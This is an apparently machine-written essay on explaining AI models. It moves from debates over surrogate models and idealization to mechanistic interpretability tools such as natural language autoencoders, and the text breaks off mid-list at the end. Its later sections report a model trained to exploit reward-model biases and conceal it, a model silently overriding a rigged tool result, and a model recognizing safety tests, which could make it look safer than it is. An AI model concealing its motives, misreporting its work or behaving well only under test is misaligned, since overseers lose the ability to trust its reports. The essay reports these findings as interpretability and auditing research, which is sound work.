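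Rudin recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions, partly for practical reasons. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in a form is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. The program also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but many may not know that the program omits it, which they could see if the model were a short list of rules.

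Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. A list of three rules that uses only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing those improved the predictions significantly.

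Páez reports a similar result for bail decisions. Jung and colleagues derived a checklist from 165,000 cases with two items, the defendant's age and any previous failure to appear in court. It did as well as random forests (large collections of decision trees) given 64 items. Páez discusses the checklist as a simple surrogate, but Jung and colleagues fitted it to court records rather than to another model's outputs, so it is the kind of readable model that Rudin wants.

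This is good evidence about courts and other places where the data come in meaningful columns, but it doesn't extend to every task. Fleisher points out that many developers see a large accuracy advantage for neural networks in image recognition, game playing and translation. Rudin hopes to make image models partly readable too, but nobody has a list of rules that can do what a large language model does. For tasks like these, the alternative to an imperfect explanation may be no explanation.

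### Fleisher's reply: a surrogate is a model of a model

Fleisher accepts that surrogates work differently from their targets and sometimes disagree with them, and replies that the same is true of many successful scientific models. Scientists deliberately put falsehoods, called *idealizations*, into their models to make the subject easier to grasp. A standard example is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT$$

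which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of $n$ moles of gas, with $R$ a constant. It treats the molecules as if they took up no space and never attracted one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both falsehoods, using two constants $a$ and $b$ that differ from gas to gas:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-liter container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation give pressures that differ by about 0.4%. In a half-liter container, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. The ideal gas law's false assumptions therefore cause a serious error only in the smaller container, and physicists know roughly when such errors become serious. A student who learns only the ideal gas law still learns something real about gases.

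Some idealizations are far more drastic. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that fails to find food may receive regurgitated blood from another. Biologists explain how this could evolve with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player does better in any single round by refusing to help, but players do better in the long run by helping each other. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how real bats evolve, but leaving them out lets biologists see the effect of reciprocity.

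Fleisher's account of understanding explains why such models succeed. In this account, someone understands why a thing happened if they accept an explanation containing information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in how changing one thing would change another, and it can have exceptions. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and a partly false model can provide a good deal of it.

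Fleisher then argues that LIME's distortions serve the same purposes as idealizations in science. They simplify, since a person could compute LIME's linear formula with pen and paper. They also indicate which factors make no difference. The gas law does this by setting the attraction between molecules to zero, and LIME by graying out the unimportant parts of an image. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies, the remaining parts showed snow, so the classifier was relying on the background. Finally, LIME's distortions focus attention on one pattern over others, as the bat model does. LIME gives little weight to very large changes in the input, which are rarely useful to someone who wants a different decision next time.

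If this is right, a surrogate may still give understanding despite using a different algorithm and having imperfect fidelity. Fleisher notes that a crude mistake can also make a model simpler, so these three features are evidence of a good idealization only if the model also predicts well and has the other usual marks of success. He concedes that many current surrogates may not meet this standard, since explanation methods disagree with one another and people can manipulate them. He claims only that nothing in principle prevents surrogates from giving real understanding.

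The gas example refutes the general claim that a false model with a different mechanism can't help anyone understand its target. It doesn't establish that LIME resembles the gas law in a particular case. LIME can gray out a patch of an image that matters a great deal in combination with another patch, and the picture will look as convincing as one that shows every important patch.

Fleisher answers the worry that surrogates may be just-so stories by arguing that we are in roughly the same position with scientific models, since we can understand the evolution of bats only through models. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment on it perfectly and change any part of it at will, which biologists cannot do with bats. Developers can therefore usually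 check whether a distortion is harmless for a given purpose, so they have less excuse for assuming that it is without checking.

### Páez on toy surrogates for lay users

Unlike physicists, who have years of training in where the gas law fails, patients and loan applicants have no training in where surrogates fail. Páez asks how very simple surrogates, such as short decision trees and lists of rules, could help these people, and compares these "toy surrogates" to the toy models that scientists use to begin understanding a subject. One difference is that a toy model in science represents something in the world, while a toy surrogate represents another model, which may have learned correlations with no causal basis.

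Páez doesn't think toy surrogates fit either of the main kinds of idealization that philosophers recognize. *Galilean* idealizations are simplifications that scientists adopt because the full problem is currently too hard, and hope to remove later. Removing every simplification from a surrogate would give back the target model, which nobody could follow in the first place. *Aristotelian* idealizations strip a subject down to the factors that truly make a difference. That requires a fact about which factors those are, but the algorithms that produce small trees and rule lists can return many different ones that are about equally accurate. (Computer scientists call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.)

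Páez concludes that we cannot expect a surrogate to be structurally similar to its target. The two may be different types of algorithm and may use different features, and there is no known "ground truth" for deciding between rival surrogates. The value of a surrogate must therefore come from what people can do with it.

The claim about ground truth seems too strong. It holds if the only evidence is how well each surrogate matches the target model's outputs on ordinary cases, but people can also experiment on the target model. If one tree splits on income and another on district, and both match a lender's past decisions, a developer can change only the district and see whether the target model's output changes. Surrogates that imitate a model equally well can therefore differ in how well they explain it.

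Páez proposes judging understanding by performance. A person understands a model if they can use it successfully and correctly work out what it would do with a different input. This view is attractive partly because researchers can test it. A toy surrogate has to approximate the target model reasonably well, and user studies have to confirm that its intended readers can work with it.

Bastani and colleagues extracted a small decision tree from a random forest that classified patients as having a high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. The tree predicted less accurately than the forest but better than other simple models. When asked questions such as which groups of patients were at risk, people answered more of them correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. Tests with users are not yet normal practice. In a survey cited by Páez, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations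 included user studies.

Performance is a sensible test of understanding, but it still requires accuracy. An answer to "what would the model do if my cholesterol were lower?" is correct only if it matches what the target model would do. A surrogate can pass the test even if it is wrong about cases its users never ask about, so the test is much less demanding than perfect fidelity.

Patients also care more about diabetes than about their score. Páez suggests that the tree could help them change their habits, because it indicates that lower cholesterol and less smoking can together move someone into the low-risk group. But he grants that it contains no causal information. The forest's inputs included the patients' prescriptions. If the forest treats a certain drug as a sign of disease, giving up the drug would improve a patient's score and possibly damage their health. A patient could understand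 the model perfectly by Páez's standard and still conclude that they should give up the drug.

### Sullivan's test for idealizations

A distortion can be useful, so being false isn't enough to make it harmful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. Both contain deliberate falsehoods. To save computation, the Dutch model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. The institute later dropped this assumption because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms.

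Researchers using the SIDEs framework (separating idealizations from deceptive explanations) have to determine what an explanation is for, which kind of idealization suits that purpose and what justifies it, which rule the explanation has to pass, and whether readers will understand its limits. An explanation can fail at any of these steps, or because the steps don't fit together.

Sullivan tests the leading methods as if they were *minimalist* idealizations, which may distort only what makes no difference to the result. (This is the type that Páez calls Aristotelian.) Sullivan considers three possible rules. With $h$ for the target model and $g$ for the explainer's model, they are:

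| Rule | What it requires | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Map | $g(x) = h(x)$ for every input $x$ | A surrogate can pass while using the wrong features |
| Elimination | Removing any features that $g$ treats as irrelevant leaves the decision of $h$ unchanged | Someone has to test each decision separately |
| Prob | Another rule holds with a probability above some threshold $t$ | The most probable reason may not be the actual one |

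LIME and SHAP fail the map rule. In one comparison Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but there is indirect evidence of failure, because Slack and colleagues made both LIME and SHAP hide the feature that mattered most to a classifier. The probabilistic rule is easier to pass and may be good enough for developers looking for bugs, but people usually want to know the actual reason for a decision.

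The map rule seems too strict to be a fair test, since even the ideal gas law fails it, as the half-liter container shows. The law is a good approximation within a known range, and it would be reasonable to ask the same of LIME near the case it explains. Elimination is a better rule for someone who has received a decision. It resembles the sufficient reasons of the previous section, which guarantee a decision whatever the other inputs are. But like Shapley values, it depends on what replaces a removed input. Sullivan's verdict on LIME and SHAP is therefore plausible, but it depends on a test that nobody had run.

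Counterfactual explanations state what change in the input would have changed the output, such as "you would have received the loan if you had owed $5,000 less". Their proponents argue that these statements can't be false, because running the target model on the changed input confirms them. Sullivan replies that they still idealize, because many different changes would reverse a decision and the explainer selects a few of them as the ones that matter.

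Which factors an explanation should include depends on its purpose. Suppose that race made the biggest difference to a loan refusal. Someone who wants to understand the decision needs to know this, but the applicant can't act on it, so an explainer designed to give practical advice would leave it out and mention the applicant's debt instead. The advice might be good, but it would hide the discrimination from anyone who thought the debt was the main reason for the refusal.

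Advice also has to be right about the world, since changing one fact about a person often changes others. An applicant who uses savings to pay off a debt reduces both, and the lender's model may count both. According to a survey that Sullivan cites, most methods for generating such advice don't try to model these connections. Researchers also tend to test whether the advice helps people understand the model better, when they should test whether people can follow the advice.

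Sullivan's main remedy is to use several methods together. Chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds, each capturing something the other misses, and LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations might similarly complement one another. Using several methods would also make manipulation harder, since attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did work on LIME. But Sullivan admits that nobody has a rule for weighing conflicting explanations and that several explanations at once can overwhelm people, so this remedy may suit only engineers who audit models. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed already had several explanations to compare, and this often left them unsure which to believe.

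Another possibility is that explainers need a new theory of idealization. Scientists usually ignore local details to see a general pattern, whereas LIME distorts the general pattern to describe one case. Sullivan is open to this but insists that someone would have to justify the new practice. Relabeling a method's failures as a new kind of idealization would not be enough. Practical advice has a simpler remedy: present it as a recommendation and make clear that it is not the reason for the decision.

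### Too complicated or false

Philosophers call an explanation *factive* if it has to be true. Beisbart and Räz describe a dilemma about factive explanations of neural networks. A true explanation would be too complicated for anyone to use, and a simple one would be false, so neither appears to help.

Their suggested solution is to require truth of explanations but not of understanding. On this view, nobody can yet explain how large networks work, and perhaps nobody ever will, but people can still gain a moderate understanding of them from simplified models. They may not have to believe anything false to do so, just as a physicist can use the ideal gas law without believing that molecules take up no space. Oh uses a similar idea, "bounded factivity", to defend post hoc explanation in science.

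Beisbart and Räz note that some philosophers can't use this solution because they hold that to understand something is to know, or come close to knowing, an explanation of it. If these philosophers require truth of either explanation or understanding, they must require it of both. They therefore have to give up the requirement for both or show that it is compatible with idealized models.

The solution also depends on who is using the simplified model. An engineer who knows how LIME works can read its chart as a rough guide to the effects of small changes in the input. An applicant who sees the same chart will probably take it as a statement of why the lender refused. If so, the chart gives the engineer some understanding but leaves the applicant with a false belief. Sullivan makes the same point about the gas law, whose users generally know enough physics to see where the idealizations are.

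The dilemma would be less serious if networks were simpler than they look. Ayonrinde and Jaburi study the assumptions behind *mechanistic interpretability*, which examines a network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs. They argue that a network that succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that these give it an internal structure that researchers can find. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" if its steps match the network's. They contrast such explanations with "epistemic" ones, which may use idealizations to make something understandable or predictable without corresponding to anything real. Most surrogates would count as epistemic.

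Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* for the hope that people could understand the structure researchers find in a network. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the network's behavior, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, this is true of most of the important behavior. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect what a network does but which a person could not understand with any amount of teaching or translation.

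If the principle is true, networks have explanations that are both true and possible to grasp, and the dilemma disappears, at least for experts with enough time. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they offer no arguments for the principle. They restrict it to systems within "some explanatory complexity class" and leave the definition of that class to future work. Networks' ability to generalize is weak support for the principle, because it suggests only that their behavior has a compact description. A compressed computer file is also compact, they note, but no easier to understand than the original. They also accept that some networks may have memorized answers or rely on a jumble of faulty shortcuts.

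A proof of the principle would show that understandable explanations exist, but the hardness results in the previous section suggest that finding them could still take an impractical amount of computation. A refused applicant would also need a much shorter explanation than a team of researchers would. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of precision depends on what people want an explanation for. Someone would have to simplify the true account for the applicant, and would face the same questions about which distortions are harmless and which are harmful.

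### What each side has to show

The same surrogate can be fine for one question and misleading for another. Suppose a surrogate predicts risk scores accurately from race, although the target model uses only age and criminal history. A policymaker could use the surrogate to learn how high and low scores are distributed between racial groups, but a defendant who used it to learn why their own score is high would get a false answer. There is little point in asking whether a surrogate gives understanding without specifying the question it is meant to answer.

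People who defend a surrogate should therefore state which questions it can answer and for which cases, then query the target model to check that the distortions don't change those answers. They also need evidence that the intended readers know where the surrogate stops being reliable. The standard is higher when the reader is owed a justification. Fleisher, who defends useful falsehoods, says that a lender fails to respect an applicant's right to an explanation if it cites low income when something else caused the refusal.

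Critics need to show either that a surrogate's falsehoods affect something the reader needs to know or that a readable model would work as well. Showing that surrogates are partly false isn't enough, since the gas law is partly false too. Rudin has shown that a readable model works as well for predicting rearrest, where three rules match a program with more than 130 inputs. A court that can use the three rules has no good reason to settle for an approximate explanation of the program.

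## Training models to describe another model's internal states

No list of three rules can replace a large language model, so anyone who wants to understand one has to explain the model itself. Surrogates are of limited help because they leave out everything between a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose two lenders use different networks to make exactly the decisions in the earlier four-row table. One network stores the four types of applicant as separate cases. The other counts how many of the two facts (a stable job, a recent move) are true of the applicant, and approves the applicant if exactly one is true. Global surrogates, LIME and Shapley values would give identical explanations of the two networks.

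Two networks that agree on all the tested inputs may still disagree on new ones. This hardly matters when there are only four types of applicant, because a regulator could try all four, but nobody can try every photograph or paragraph of text.

### The case for looking inside

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that using a system safely requires anticipating what it will do in untested situations. In their view, LIME and counterfactual explanations answer narrow questions well but don't reveal how a network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, even when many such methods are run separately. They argue that people need *functional* understanding, which means knowing what the parts of the network do and how they work together. They therefore want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking them into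 working parts and experimenting on the parts. They add that the EU's AI Act requires the overseers of high-risk systems to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of those systems.

One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. An explainer that highlights the label shows that it mattered, but not why. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and predicts others like it. Someone could have found the weakness by testing CLIP on labeled fruit, but they would have had to think of that test first, and knowing about the neurons gives them a reason to try it.

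The best evidence that such research can succeed comes from a team led by Chris Olah, which studied an image classifier called InceptionV1. The team generated images that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families and followed their connections back to the input. They found a group of neurons that detects curves by combining edges into lines and lines into curves. The group spans five early layers and uses about 50,000 parameters. To test whether these neurons were instead detecting particular curved objects, the researchers showed the model artificial curves in various colors and fills, and the neurons still responded. One team member then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the team's account, and it behaved much like the original.

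Building a working copy is a demanding test, and Kästner and Crook are right to give it weight. But detecting curves is a small part of classifying images, so the study falls well short of the whole-system understanding they call for. They also consider the objection that large models have too many parameters for this kind of work (GPT-3 has 175 billion). They reply that the same patterns recur throughout a network and that researchers can automate much of the search. Automating it usually means training, or at least prompting, another model to produce the explanations.

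### Labeling neurons one at a time

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a new activation for every token at every layer, so even a short prompt produces a huge quantity of numbers. An obvious first step is to pick one neuron and find out what kind of text makes it respond.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes three steps. First, GPT-4 writes a short label for a neuron based on passages of text and the neuron's responses to them. It then uses the label to predict how the neuron would respond. Finally, a score measures how well the predicted responses match the real ones. The label is in effect a surrogate for a single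 neuron, and the score measures its fidelity.

OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 of GPT-2's neurons. Just over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people did. Even a good label covers only what makes a neuron respond, and not what the response does to the rest of the network. A neuron that responds to periods might help the model capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. (A later evaluation, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the labels that had seemed most certain.)

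### Finding better units than neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, "dog", "Paris" and "past tense", by the activations

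$$d = (1,\,0), \qquad p = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad t = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

All three concepts change the value of the first neuron, so studying that neuron alone would be confusing. Someone who knew the three directions could easily interpret the layer.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns such directions. It takes an activation $a$, computes a strength $s_i$ for each of a large number of candidate features, and tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

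$$s = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,s, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i s_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes using many features at once. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) calls this the leading technique for breaking activations into features.

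The two-neuron layer shows why the second term is needed. The activation $(1, 0)$ equals both $d$ and $2d + p + t$, so either description rebuilds it perfectly. The first has a total strength of 1 and the second has 4, so training favors the first, which correctly reports only a dog.

The output is a list of the few features active on a given token. These features have no names, so a person or a language model has to read the texts that activate each one most strongly and write a label. A feature that closely matches a concept may have little effect on the network's output. Munigety switched off fifteen features in GPT-2 that each responded to a particular person's name, and the model still picked the right name in 98% of the test prompts.

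### Tracing the steps between input and output

A list of active features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. To find out, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trains features to do part of the network's computation. A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each token. A *cross-layer transcoder* learns to predict the outputs of the neuron blocks from the activations that feed into them. Its loss again combines prediction error with a penalty for using many features. Putting the transcoder in place of the neuron blocks gives a *replacement model*, a surrogate that imitates the target model's internal steps as well as its outputs.

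Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model for a small 18-layer language model imitates the original only roughly. On prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence, the two models agreed on the most likely next token in 50% of cases. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore copy the original's attention patterns and add a correction wherever the replacement model's internal values differ from the original's. These changes force the outputs to match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

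The result for each prompt is an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are mainly the active features. An arrow from one feature to another shows how much the first adds to the second. Its strength is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection, and a feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of the arrows into it. A complete graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behavior that the graph explains. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

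Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly answered "Austin". It could have produced this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorized a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside these two steps.

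The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. When they turned the Texas features down and the California features up on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

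The swap is strong evidence for the two-step account, but only for one prompt. A model that had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin should not output the capital of California when someone replaces Texas with California partway through the computation. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, that their published examples are the successes, and that even these capture a small fraction of what the model does. Other groups have since applied the method to open models, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools.

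### Asking questions about an activation

Reading an attribution graph takes training and patience. An *activation oracle* is instead a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model. They give the copy a prompt containing the number of the layer the activations came from, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the copy processes the placeholders, they scale the target model's activations to the same size as the copy's own and add them.

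An untrained copy does this badly, so Karvonen and colleagues train it on about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions the target model received, such as what tone it should adopt, and others are yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. The rest require the copy to give the words that came just before or after the activations. The researchers chose the original texts, so they know the right answers.

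In the more interesting tests, the oracle had to report information that was not in any text it could reconstruct. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had trained to play a guessing game, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle had never received activations from these altered models. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that uses the model's internal states. On another task, involving instructions hidden in a coded part of the prompt, the oracle's lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%.

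In a third test, they trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people and then gave the models only a name. Oracles for the open models could state facts such as the person's favorite food about 14% of the time, and untrained copies about 5%. These scores are low, but they matter because on easier questions an oracle may work out what the original text was and answer from that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a severe and common failure in models of this type. In this test, the favorite food isn't in the text, so the oracle must have obtained it from somewhere else.

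Oracles are trained to answer and never to express uncertainty, so they often guess. Their training also requires examples with known answers, but the most interesting contents of an activation are often those that nobody knows about. An investigator who has no idea why a model is misbehaving may also not know what to ask.

### Learning to describe activations without an answer key

*Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, remove the need for questions and known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the design, which is based on the idea that a good description of an activation should contain enough information to rebuild it. Researchers can measure how close the rebuilt activation is to the original without knowing what the original means.

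The system uses two language models, both based on the target model. The *verbalizer* $V$ receives an activation $a$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description $e$ of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* $R$ receives only the description and outputs an activation. It contains the target model's layers only up to the one under study, followed by a simple linear step. Training tries to make the average squared error small:

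$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{e \sim V(a)}\big[\lVert a - R(e)\rVert^2\big]$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), where $\bar a$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_a\,\lVert a - \bar a\rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A score of 0.7 means the reconstructor's error is 30% of the error from always outputting the average.

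This loss doesn't require the description to be readable, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code that carries a lot of information but that people can't understand. This seems to have happened in early experiments, where some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE was rising.

To fix this, the researchers gave the verbalizer and reconstructor a better starting point. They cut off passages of text at random places and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the target model's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude wrote the summaries without access to the activations, so they are guesses about what matters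 in a text. The finished verbalizer keeps their style of short paragraphs with topic headings.

The main training then repeats a cycle in which the verbalizer describes a batch of activations and the reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation from its description. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbalizer's weights to make descriptions that led to good reconstructions more likely, using the negative of the squared error as the reward. The reconstructor's weights change in the ordinary way, to reduce its error on the same descriptions. To keep the text readable, the researchers also subtract from the reward a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In training of this kind, the penalty usually compares the model's current word choices with those of its starting version.

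By the end of training, the FVE had risen to between 0.6 and 0.8 for autoencoders trained on three Claude models. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording the descriptions, or translating them into French, lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the meaning of the words.

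Training and running a verbalizer takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Once trained, a verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so investigators can't apply it to every token of a long conversation.

### Changing a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues had already used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, so it had apparently planned the rhyme.

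Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same line to the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit again and again, though it also quoted phrases that weren't in the prompt. (The verbalizer often confabulates such details, so the researchers look for repeated themes and give little weight to single claims.)

To find out whether the model used this plan, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference between them, $\Delta = R(e_{\text{mouse}}) - R(e_{\text{rabbit}})$. They added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break, with a number $\alpha$ to set the strength:

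$$a \;\rightarrow\; a + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation with the reconstructed "mouse" version had no effect on Opus 4.6, so the description captured only part of the plan.

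The push may have worked simply because the edited description contained the word "mouse" many times, which could have made the model more likely to say "mouse" whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation from the formula, and applied the difference as before. Odd answers became much more common, and a random push of the same kind had less effect. The edit didn't name the answer it produced, so it must have worked through something closer to the meaning of the formula. The setup is fragile, though, and the model's preference for even numbers doesn't seem to appear when people use Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's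 public interface.

### Tracing a wrong language to its source

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer over one conversation that ended in Russian. The resulting descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began.

The references to Russian started before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word was not the cue. The researchers then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In every one, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply well in advance, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This rules out the verbalizer simply mentioning foreign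 languages at random.

The pattern suggested that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data but left the replies untranslated, which would have taught the model to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. Retraining the model without them would test this explanation more directly. Still, the descriptions led to a specific, correct prediction about the training data, which would be a surprising coincidence if the verbalizer had invented the Russian speaker.

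### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Case studies don't show how often a tool helps, because researchers tend to publish the ones that worked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also ran a contest with a known answer, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Those researchers first trained it on fabricated documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases of *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

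The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the target model and use various tools. To win, it had to do more than notice the chocolate; it had to establish that the target model's strange behaviors all came from knowledge of reward models' biases.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the verbalizer on the reply and found the behavior described as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

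This is a large relative improvement, but an auditor with the new tool still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The researchers had adjusted the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems fair but probably helps this kind of tool. When auditors could search only the collection of texts that contained the fabricated documents, a plain search did very well and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder helps most when an investigator doesn't have the relevant data, or has too much to know where to look.

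### What an investigator can find inside a model

These tools need access to the target model's activations. A regulator who can only submit test applications to a lender's system is limited to surrogates and direct queries. An investigator with access to activations can learn about intermediate steps, such as the one from Dallas to Texas, and about information the model contains but leaves out of its answers.

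In one test of Opus 4.6, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they later outweighed the features for the tool's 92. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. Varying the tool's result could show from the outside whether the answer depended on it, and a surrogate could record that dependence, but neither would explain why the model ignored the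 tool.

A model may represent things that do not affect its answers in any of the cases people have tested. Before releasing a model, Anthropic places it in simulated situations where it could do harm, such as deleting important files. In one test of destructive coding, the verbalizer's descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 was treating the situation as a test in 16% of cases, although the model's output never mentioned this. In ordinary conversations with users, the figure was below 1%. Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, but they tended to fall when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, as one would expect if they measured something real. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its results will make it look safer than it is, and a surrogate fitted to those results will reproduce the good behavior without revealing the problem.

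## When the explaining model is itself opaque

A second language model writes the descriptions that indicate Opus 4.6 is treating a situation as a test. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' design, this verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model, so describing the activations of Gemma-3-27B takes another network with 27 billion weights. For the three Claude models, the reconstructor adds a network about two-thirds the size of the target, which makes the whole explainer larger than the model it explains. People who cannot follow the target model cannot follow the explainer either, so they need some other reason to believe its descriptions.

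### An explainer for the explainer

This problem leads to a regress argument:

1. People want an explanation of the target model $h$ because they cannot follow how it works.
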